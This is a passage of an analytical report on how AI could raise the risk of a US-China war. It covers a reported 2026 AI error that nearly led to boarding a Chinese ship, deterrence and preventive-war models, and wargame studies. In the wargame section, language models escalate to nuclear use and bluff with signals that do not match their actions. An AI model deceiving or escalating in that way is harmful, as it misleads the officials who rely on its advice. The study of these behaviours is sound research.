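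Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a plunge in American share prices that mostly reversed within about half an hour. A five-second pause in trading on one futures exchange stopped the slide there. Rival armed forces have no shared exchange that could impose such a pause. There is no known case of two military AI systems driving each other into a clash, so the case for this danger still rests mainly on reasoning and analogy.

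An early case is most likely to involve uncrewed vessels. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in June a small American drone boat came within metres of the Chinese destroyer *Nanchang* about 330 miles north-west of Guam, and that the destroyer shadowed it for 20 minutes. The boat was broadcasting its position, which probably helped. The Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war privatised* describes how a private company's drone photographed a Chinese warship 105 kilometres off the Philippines in June 2026. Both governments responded officially, although possibly no government had chosen to send the drone there. If a software fault made such a boat ram a warship, the warship's captain would have to guess whether someone had ordered it.

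Blame is hardest to assign in cyberspace. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) make it more likely that the wrong party will be blamed, in at least two ways. An agent could do damage its operator never intended, and a small group could use agents to launch an attack that looks like a state's.

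The AI tool used in an operation may also mislead investigators about who is responsible. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) mentions an Iran-linked actor who used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to track US naval forces. Anthropic found and stopped this activity. If it had not, a victim who traced such an operation would have found an American product. Such suspicion matters most during a crisis, when a failure in a warning system or a power grid would look like the first step of an attack.

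### The Chinese ship incident

The clearest reported case of an AI error nearly causing a confrontation between the United States and China dates from the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) and other accounts of their report give this sequence:

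1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, although the ship was in the Middle East.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again, this time to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
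4. Commanders took the report to be accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off.

The ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

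Every important detail rests on people whom CNN did not name, and some details have more support than others.

| Claim | Support in CNN's report |
|---|---|
| US forces prepared to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | The other two |
| The intelligence was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
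| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system | CNN could not find out |

The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* is the source for how the four divided over the boarding party and the aircraft. It also says a special operations analyst discovered the error, while the other accounts say officials who reviewed the report did. The Post's version is probably a mistake, since an analyst at the special operations command had written the report.

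The check caught the error, but only after aircraft had taken off. It seems to have depended on officials' curiosity, because CNN found that different parts of the military use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. A reviewer could easily have missed this one. The analyst had used AI to format the finding, which made a guess look like a normal intelligence product and gave readers no obvious reason to ask where it came from. The KGB's London station did something similar in 1984 when it sent newspaper stories to Moscow in urgent cables.

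How close the two countries came to war is much less certain. According to *The Maritime Executive*, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, a more cautious judgement than that of CNN's source. There is a precedent from 1993, when the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. The affair left lasting resentment in China but did not lead to fighting.

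The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 2026, AI seems to have added speed and let a single analyst produce a polished report without needing colleagues to agree with it. The greater danger in 2026 came from the US plan for an armed boarding during a war. If Beijing had seen the aircraft approaching, it would not have known about the faulty report and would have had to guess why Americans were seizing its ship.

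### How the governments responded

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the AFP news agency, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). So the US government had neither confirmed nor denied the story in its first days.

Congress reacted more openly. Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate both the ship incident and a US strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had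 reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. They also asked whether there had been other significant, undisclosed failures. The senators were relying on press reports too, so their letter does not corroborate CNN's account.

A New York Times reporter asked about the story at a briefing in Beijing on 21 September. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said he was not aware of it, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026* (2026). He was also promoting President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, so he had little reason to start a quarrel.

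The state-run Global Times said more. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Feng (2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who called for mechanisms to stop technical failures from becoming security crises and said these would not require either side to share algorithms or military models. The American proposal for mutual notification of AI incidents was pending that same month. Both sides' restraint is mildly reassuring, because either government could have used the incident as a pretext for confrontation. But the restraint may only reflect the timing of the summit.

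### Wargames with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test of how language models would behave if they made such decisions themselves. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

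All five models tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably. Countries built up their arms even in the neutral situation, where GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm was the most erratic, and once justified a nuclear attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now very old, and the study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better with the same options.

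Max Lamparth and colleagues added that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024. They had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then asked OpenAI models to simulate the same teams. The humans and models agreed considerably on the overall course of action but differed on many individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model was used and whether it first had to simulate a discussion among the players. Those discussions were implausibly harmonious. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that such simulations are a poor substitute for human wargames.

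Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action, and the models used this to bluff.

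At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons meant for the battlefield) in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, although eight of the available options allowed it. Threats provoked the opponent more often than they made it back down.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior in Payne's games, which is especially relevant to decision speed. The model was cautious in open-ended games and lost all of them. In games with a known final turn, it was much more aggressive and won 75%. A researcher who tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it was peaceful. Armed forces could make the same mistake if they test an AI adviser only in calm conditions.

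These experiments are good evidence about how the tested models behave in a written game. As evidence about armed forces they are weak, for several reasons:

- No army is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, while the models in these games had no superior to overrule them.
- Nothing happened to a model that destroyed its country. A model may also treat the exercise as fiction, in which a crisis usually gets worse. Human experts in wargames face no real stakes either, but they can at least draw on their own fear of war.
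- The designers' choices affect the results. Payne's rules sometimes turned an action into a more violent one by chance, to imitate accidents. Such accidents occurred in 86% of his games, a figure that says nothing about how often they happen in reality.
- There were few games and few models, and developers have since replaced all of these models.

The results are more useful as a warning about AI advice. If a model tends to escalate when it plays a president, it may also favour escalation when it ranks options for a real one, and automation bias could lead officials to accept the error. A more informative experiment would give serving officers AI advice with deliberate errors, put them under time pressure, and count how many errors they caught.

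### How AI could steady decisions

AI could also help prevent wars by providing more good information. A system that compared satellite data with radar might have identified the reflected sunlight in 1983 before Petrov had to trust his own judgement. An AI tool that traced every claim in an intelligence report to its source might have kept the report about the Chinese ship from reaching a commander. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, if they do not feel obliged to act at once.

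Some experimental evidence supports this. Marine Insight's *Chinese AI System Cuts Simulated Coastguard Weapons-Use Risk From 0.3% To Zero* describes a system that helps coastguard commanders judge whether another vessel is passing through, fishing, or trying to harass them. In computer simulations, it eliminated the use of lethal weapons by a Chinese coastguard vessel. The strength of this evidence depends on how many encounters the researchers simulated. If the true risk were still 0.3%, 1,000 encounters would have about a 5% chance of producing no lethal incident. In a simulation, the designers also know each vessel's intentions, which a commander at sea has to judge.

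AI's effect seems to depend mostly on whether anyone checks its output against independent evidence before acting. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that analysts should keep comparing several sources, as they traditionally have. Armed forces that adopt AI to move faster may be tempted to skip this because it takes time.

### Promises to keep humans in control

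On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and jointly affirmed for the first time the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is short, Russia had no part in it, and neither government can verify the other's compliance. It still has some value, because an official who proposed automating a launch decision would now have to contradict the president's public position.

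The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who orders a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles has technically kept the promise. The same is true if AI drafts the list of options, estimates the enemy's losses, or recommends moving weapons to a higher alert. People also made every decision in the Chinese ship incident, and the trouble came from the machine's output.

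Earlier American wording was broader. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some warning and advice, although the wording doesn't specify what the human has to do. A framework accompanying National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden signed in October 2024, restated this rule as a prohibition on certain uses of AI.

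The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, as the three senators complained in their letter, so the status of the broader rule is unclear. Congress did include a statement of policy in the defence act for 2025, saying that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. But this wording, too, mainly covers how decisions are carried out.

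International commitments on military AI have been losing support from the two leading powers. In February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible military use of AI, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration, but the United States and China did not. At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States had endorsed the declaration and China had declined.

### Military AI rules and near misses as signals

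Rules that require a person to approve the use of force are the easiest signal to read, because governments publish many of them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last reissued in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and has senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Removing either review would be a bad sign, especially if officials cited China's progress as the reason. Senators accused the Pentagon of harassing an American AI company that did not want its products used in fully autonomous lethal operations. If that is right, the department wants at least the option of using AI in such operations. A new rule that extended human control to nuclear warning and advice would be a good sign.

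Requirements for testing and evaluation may be more informative, because meeting them takes money and time. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's office for operational testing from 94 people to 46. The office reviews all major weapons, so the cut was not specifically about AI, but it left fewer independent reviewers for AI systems while the number of those systems was growing. Restoring the staff, or publishing error rates for AI used in intelligence, would be an improvement.

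Deployment has sped up. Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 is meant to make the American military an "AI-first" force. It covers work from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the process of finding and striking a target, and is meant to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff at all levels of classification. Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials justify the speed partly by saying that the United States must not fall behind in case it one day has to face China.

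This resembles the earlier example of a government that drops a safety check and cites its rival as the reason. It is moderately good evidence of racing, though parts of it have innocent explanations. New administrations often revoke their predecessors' memoranda, and any large organisation might want chatbots for budgeting and logistics. The Pentagon has also kept its principles that military AI must be traceable, reliable and governable. But enforcing those principles matters more than keeping them on paper, and the ship incident suggests that in at least one case nobody enforced them until very late.

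UN votes are a weaker signal because they commit a government to little. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. A state may object to the wording or the forum, so neither vote shows that a government wants machines to launch missiles. A change in a country's vote is more informative. In the same session the United States opposed a resolution on autonomous weapons, though it had not opposed the equivalent text a year earlier. The autumn 2025 votes are a useful baseline for judging later sessions.

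Disclosed near misses are the most direct evidence of machine error, but also the easiest to misread. The number of reported incidents depends on how many happen and what share of them becomes public. Suppose 20 incidents occur in one year and 10% become public, which makes two reports. The next year, better procedures cut incidents to 15, but a new disclosure rule makes 40% of them public, which makes six reports. Reports have tripled although incidents have fallen by a quarter. A country with no reports may be hiding its incidents, so comparing American and Chinese totals would mainly show how secretive each country is.

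It therefore helps to note how each case became public. The ship incident emerged only after several months, through anonymous sources, which suggests that the normal channels for disclosure were not working. Accidents in weapons testing belong in a different category, because the purpose of a test is to find such faults. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, records that drone boats collided and that a support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Several such faults in trials would be less worrying than one in a crisis.

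Analysts can tell whether errors are becoming more common only if an office counts them the same way each year and reports a rate, such as false reports per thousand AI-assisted intelligence products. The inspectors general could produce the first such rate if they receive the access the senators requested. A high rate would be bad news about the technology, but publishing it would be a better sign than another leak.

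## Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead

Even a government with secure missiles and accurate warning systems can fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead in AI, meaning an advantage large enough to dominate other states before they can respond. If it expects this to happen, continued peace becomes worth less to it (a lower P in the first-strike threshold), and an early attack may start to look reasonable.

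### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rivals should nearly always be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers was the commitment problem. Suppose that one state will be much stronger next year. To prevent a war, it could promise now not to exploit its new strength, but next year it will be able to demand more, and nobody will be able to hold it to its word. The other state knows this today, so it puts little value on the promise. The two states can therefore fail to settle even if both prefer peace and neither has misjudged the other.

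A government's promise to show restraint with superintelligence would be especially hard to believe. By assumption, no other state could punish the government for changing its mind once it had superintelligence, and different leaders might be in office by then.

A simple model shows when the problem leads to war. Two states share a prize worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a disputed region. The next period's prize is worth d today, where d is a discount factor below 1, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 1/(1 − d). The declining state would win a war now with probability p and a war in the next period with probability q. (Here p is the chance of winning, not the chance that the rival will strike.) The winner keeps the whole prize for good, and war reduces each side's payoff by c.

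Fighting now is therefore worth p/(1 − d) − c to the declining state. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole prize for this period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the rival will offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then, or nothing if fighting would be worth less than nothing. The declining state attacks if

p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d · max(0, q/(1 − d) − c).

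With p = 0.5, d = 0.9 and c = 2, fighting now is worth 3, and the state attacks if q is below about 0.42. If it expects q to be 0.3, waiting is worth only 1.9. Raising the cost of war to 3 lowers the threshold only slightly, to about 0.41. But if c is 4 or more, the state never attacks, however far q falls, because the prize its rival can hand over in the current period is worth at least as much as a war.

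The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. With the cost of war set at 2, war breaks out if the chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in one period. If the same fall is spread over four periods, at 0.05 each, there is no war, because the rival can offer enough each period to make waiting worthwhile. So a long, steady American advance in AI might be much less dangerous than a sudden one that reached the same level.

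Patience makes war more likely in this model because a government that plans for the next 50 years has more to lose from a rival's rise than one that thinks about the next election. If d is only 0.5, the declining state values the future so little that it never attacks.

### Preventive war between nuclear powers

In the example, the whole stream of prizes is worth 10, so a loss of 4 from war is 40% of everything at stake. A nuclear war would surely cause a larger loss. The model therefore implies that nuclear powers should not start preventive wars against each other if they expect those wars to become nuclear.

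Nuclear weapons also make the decline itself less frightening. Fearon and IAPS expect deterrence to survive even an early superintelligence. If it does, a trailing state does not have to accept whatever the leader demands, so q matters less to it.

This reassuring result could fail in at least two ways. First, a government might believe that if it lost the AI race, it would lose far more than the prize in the model, perhaps its independence or survival. If the prize were worth 10 per period instead of 1, the cost of war needed to rule war out would rise from 4 to 40. A commentary from the Lowy Institute argues that nuclear deterrence fails if a government comes to see losing the race as worse than war.

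The other way around nuclear deterrence is to attack on a smaller scale. Suppose nuclear war would mean a loss of 50, and a covert act of sabotage has a 4% chance of leading to one. The expected loss is then only 2, which is low enough for attacks to be potentially worthwhile in the model. This example overstates the temptation, because sabotage would not win the whole prize. It might delay a rival's project by some months and then have to be repeated. But the example shows why nuclear deterrence could prevent an invasion without preventing attacks on data centres.

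Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something seemingly harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack over it. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again, especially if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

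### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known proposal for managing this fear, a form of deterrence it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade a training run or, at the extreme, physically destroy the data centres.

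Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. They expect other states to act before either happens, and because every government knows this, the threat should deter each of them from trying. Their strategy combines this deterrent with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay competitive.

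Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* collects the main objections, several of which he had made earlier with two RAND colleagues. He doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify a war. He sees no obvious threshold at which to attack, because a training run for superintelligence might look much like the one before it.

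MAIM would also have to work for years. Suppose each government reviews its rival's AI programme every month and has a 2% chance each time of wrongly concluding that the rival is making a bid for dominance. Over five years, each government would have about a 70% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A government could demand more evidence before acting, but the rival might complete its bid during the extra checks.

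This is why Mazarr expects a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He thinks MAIM inverts the logic of Cold War deterrence, because each side would openly prepare to strike first against the other's AI. MAIM would also reward a state that hid its project and raced to finish it before anyone could respond.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends threats of sabotage against the charge that they are "unilateral and coercive". It argues that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. It also predicts that norms will adapt as governments come to see what is at stake. This is a reasonable answer about legitimacy, but it doesn't help a government tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial research.

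How hard detection is depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. IAPS judges that if the rise to superintelligence takes months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond, though an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms could surprise it. But in the simple model, a state has less reason to attack when its decline is slow. MAIM might therefore be hardest to carry out after a sudden jump in AI progress, which is also when the fear of a rival's lead is strongest.

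### Studies of preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most direct study of the danger. They set out the variables that shape pressure for preventive war, applied them to three scenarios, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

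The second conclusion is surprising because in most discussions of MAIM, a frightened China attacks an American project. A plausible explanation is that a state with AGI already knows what the technology can do and may have new means of attack, while a state without it would have to attack a strong rival based on a forecast. If Burdette and Demelash are right, analysts should watch the leader at least as closely as the state that is behind.

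They offer a structured judgement, but there are no past AGI races to test it against. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, highlights the study's finding that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, but keeping them ignorant seems crazy. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or make leaders reluctant to take great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

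Exercises with human players give some support to the idea that beliefs matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on several sessions of a RAND crisis exercise in which participants advised the US government on an AGI emergency. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage urged more aggressive responses. In a separate board game, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies in an AI race. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers also found that companies generally stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally.

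These results show that intelligent people can persuade themselves to launch a preventive attack when a scenario makes the stakes clear. But players face no casualties and may want an interesting game, so the results don't establish how often real governments would do the same.

Language models are even weaker evidence on this point. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises, including some games between a rising power and a declining one. In 100% of these games, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. But one model noted in its explanation that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". That model was repeating a premise from its instructions, which is little evidence about war.

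### Riding out a rival's lead

If a state could survive a rival's breakthrough without being dominated, it would have less reason to attack in order to prevent one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a US policy on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient to attack and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

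In the commitment model, such countermeasures keep q from falling far, and resilience makes an attack on the leader's AI less likely to succeed. The aim is similar to that of survivable missiles in the Cold War, and it does not require either side to trust the other.

Mazarr proposes a similar approach called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about AI progress, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect their societies against AI-related threats. He regards the pledges as only a baseline, because the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

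He argues this because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. No single moment would then give one state complete control, and many discoveries would take years to turn into factories or weapons. If he is right, the trailing state would decline in small drops like the four in the model, none of which caused a war. But if AI begins to improve itself very rapidly, the steps could come too quickly for a government to adapt between them.

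Moving data centres underground or dispersing them protects them from attack, but it also makes it harder for a rival to see what they are being used for. A trailing state that was relying on sabotage as a last resort might feel pressed to use it before the new defences were ready. Announcing the purpose of such defences early, and building them before either side thought AGI was close, would probably help.

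### When it pays to accelerate

A government that fears a rival's lead can also respond by speeding up its own AI development. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out under what conditions two countries would choose to do this.

In the basic model, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a careful path to AGI and an accelerated path that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, which may still be valuable because that country can adopt the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the greater danger of accidents, misuse or conflict.

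A country that accelerates while its rival stays careful therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected rewards. If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: whatever the other does, each country does better by accelerating, although both would be better off if neither did.

With the invented values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two costs.

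| This country's choice | Rival careful, c = 10 | Rival accelerates, c = 10 | Rival careful, c = 30 | Rival accelerates, c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 34 | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerated | 66 | 50 | 46 | 30 |

If the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50, when they could have had 60 by staying careful. If the cost is 30, a country does best by copying its rival. Both can stay careful and get 60, but if each expects the other to accelerate, they will both accelerate and get 30. Game theorists call this second case a coordination game.

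Even in the coordination game, a country should stay careful only if it is fairly confident that its rival will too. With a loss of 30, it must put the chance that its rival will accelerate below about 47%. If the loss were 17, just above the gain from racing, the limit would be about 6%. Agreeing that a race is dangerous may therefore not be enough. Governments would also need a way to check what each other is doing, as Abraham and colleagues also conclude.

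They also studied a version in which the countries choose repeatedly and AGI may arrive in any round, so money earned along the way matters too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, accelerating alone brings a gain of 16 at a cost of 10, a net advantage of 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will stay careful only if doing so earns it at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn at least 6 more per round. This suggests that restraint will be easiest to agree on while AGI still seems far away, although governments may then see little need for it.

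Several assumptions favour racing. For example, once one country accelerates in the model, the second adds no further danger by doing the same. That seems doubtful, because two hurried projects give two chances of losing control. If the second racer added more than 16 to the shared cost, a country in this example would do better to stay careful even if its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the extensions to their model. They also assume that both countries judge the risks alike and that speed always makes AGI more dangerous.

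*Against racing to AGI* makes a different argument against treating AGI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. A race needs a finishing line, which a decisive lead would provide but ordinary economic growth does not. If the first country to reach AGI could not dominate the others, they could catch up, and there would be much less reason to race. The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that countries decide simultaneously, so it leaves out a country's ability to influence its rival's choice.

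*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds attacks to these choices, again with the United States and China as the players. In its first model, mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Root finds more room for cooperation once the players also face growing shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals. The players in such models do whatever their payoffs reward, so the models are better at showing which beliefs would lead to sabotage than whether governments hold them.

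### Could a faster race be safer?

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a faster and more transparent race, partly because the uncertain period before AGI might be long. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave many years in which governments could misjudge each other.

She also expects AGI to help. It could simulate a blockade or sanctions and show leaders how a rival might interpret them. Governments and companies could run separate simulators but agree on how to test them. If two governments' simulators predicted roughly the same consequences, their diplomats would at least start with similar expectations.

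Kreps's argument depends on transparency as well as speed, so a fast and secret race would have few of the benefits she describes. She assumes that rivals can see test results and the scale of training, and suggests that they could check these through records of computing power, hardware audits and energy use. She does not ask anyone to publish their models, but she admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not.

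Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI could reduce misunderstanding and help monitor agreements. They still oppose racing towards it, because a race would encourage secrecy, leave less time for safety research and make cooperation on that research harder. A country that raced could also lose, provoke a war, or build a system nobody could control. They particularly doubt the argument that the United States should race to gain a comfortable lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. China might not accept a growing American lead, and the American government might decide not to slow down once it was ahead.

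Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous each year would be. If a 20-year wait carries a 1% risk of war per year, the total risk is about 18%. If racing shortens the wait to five years but raises the yearly risk to 5%, the total is about 23%. At 3% per year, it would be about 14%, and Kreps would be right. Nobody knows the real figures. But the usual effects of competition seem more likely to reduce transparency than to increase it, so her case is weakest for the kind of race that governments are most likely to run.

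The danger could also change as AGI gets closer. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the competition into four phases:

1. Both the United States and China are pursuing AGI.
2. One of them is on the cusp of it.
3. One has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

The commitment problem suggests that the second phase would be dangerous, because the other state might see it as its last chance to act. Burdette and Demelash's results point more to the third phase, when the first state to get AGI might attack to keep its monopoly. CNAS warns that the phases could blur together if nobody can observe the moment when AGI appears. To become dominant, the owner of AGI would still have to use it to increase production, influence information or build new military capabilities, at a cost low enough to make this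 worthwhile.

By this scheme, the United States and China were still in the first phase when CNAS published its report in August 2026, so the most useful signals are those that would show either country approaching the second phase.

### The capability gap

The obvious measurement is how far Chinese AI models are behind American ones. In late 2026 the gap between the best public models was some months. An American government could fear losing a lead that small, though a Chinese government might still fear that it will never catch up.

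A narrowing gap can reassure China and alarm the United States, while a widening gap can do the reverse. In the commitment model, either country can face an imminent fall in its chance of winning. An analyst should therefore ask which way each government expects the gap to move, how soon, and what it thinks would happen as a result.

A lead measured in months can also become more important without getting longer. If AI made research ten times faster in both countries, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The leader might then have weapons or defences that the other side had not begun to design.

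Public test scores are an imperfect guide because the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that companies are far from ready to stop capable states from stealing their models. He expects that other countries will stay close behind the United States by default and that computing power will be their main limit. Theft could suddenly shrink the gap without affecting published scores.

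Both sides have been fairly calm about the gap. Mazarr writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts do not think they are approaching a moment of profound disadvantage, and they consider wide use of AI just as important as having the best model. This calm is probably the best single reason to think that preventive pressure is still low. A change in what Chinese officials say about catching up would be more informative than a change of a month or two in the measured lag.

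### Automated research, secrecy and state control

A rising share of AI research done by AI would be a warning that capabilities might soon jump. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably visible. But people may still choose the experiments and wait for the computers to run them, so AI's share of the code may overstate its share of the research. Major advances coming faster without a matching increase in computing power would be stronger evidence. A government that saw this happening only in its rival's laboratories would have good reason to expect its own relative position to decline suddenly.

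Secrecy about internal models could worsen that fear, but companies also keep models secret for ordinary commercial reasons or because testing is unfinished. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. A government order to classify AI research would be a much clearer warning than a delayed product. If companies reported their strongest internal models to outside inspectors, rivals might have less reason to fear a hidden lead, though only if they trusted the inspectors.

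A state takeover of an AI laboratory would suggest that the government now regarded AGI as a matter of national power. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but the leading American developers were still private companies in late 2026. A takeover might also bring better security and more caution, so its stated purpose would matter. It would be more informative in the United States than in China, where the boundary between companies and the state is less clear.

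### Talk of winning and of sabotage

American officials talk openly about winning. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "[w]e are leading China, and all others". Company leaders sometimes use similar language. In August 2026 Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such talk is weak evidence of racing, but Chinese officials may still take it seriously.

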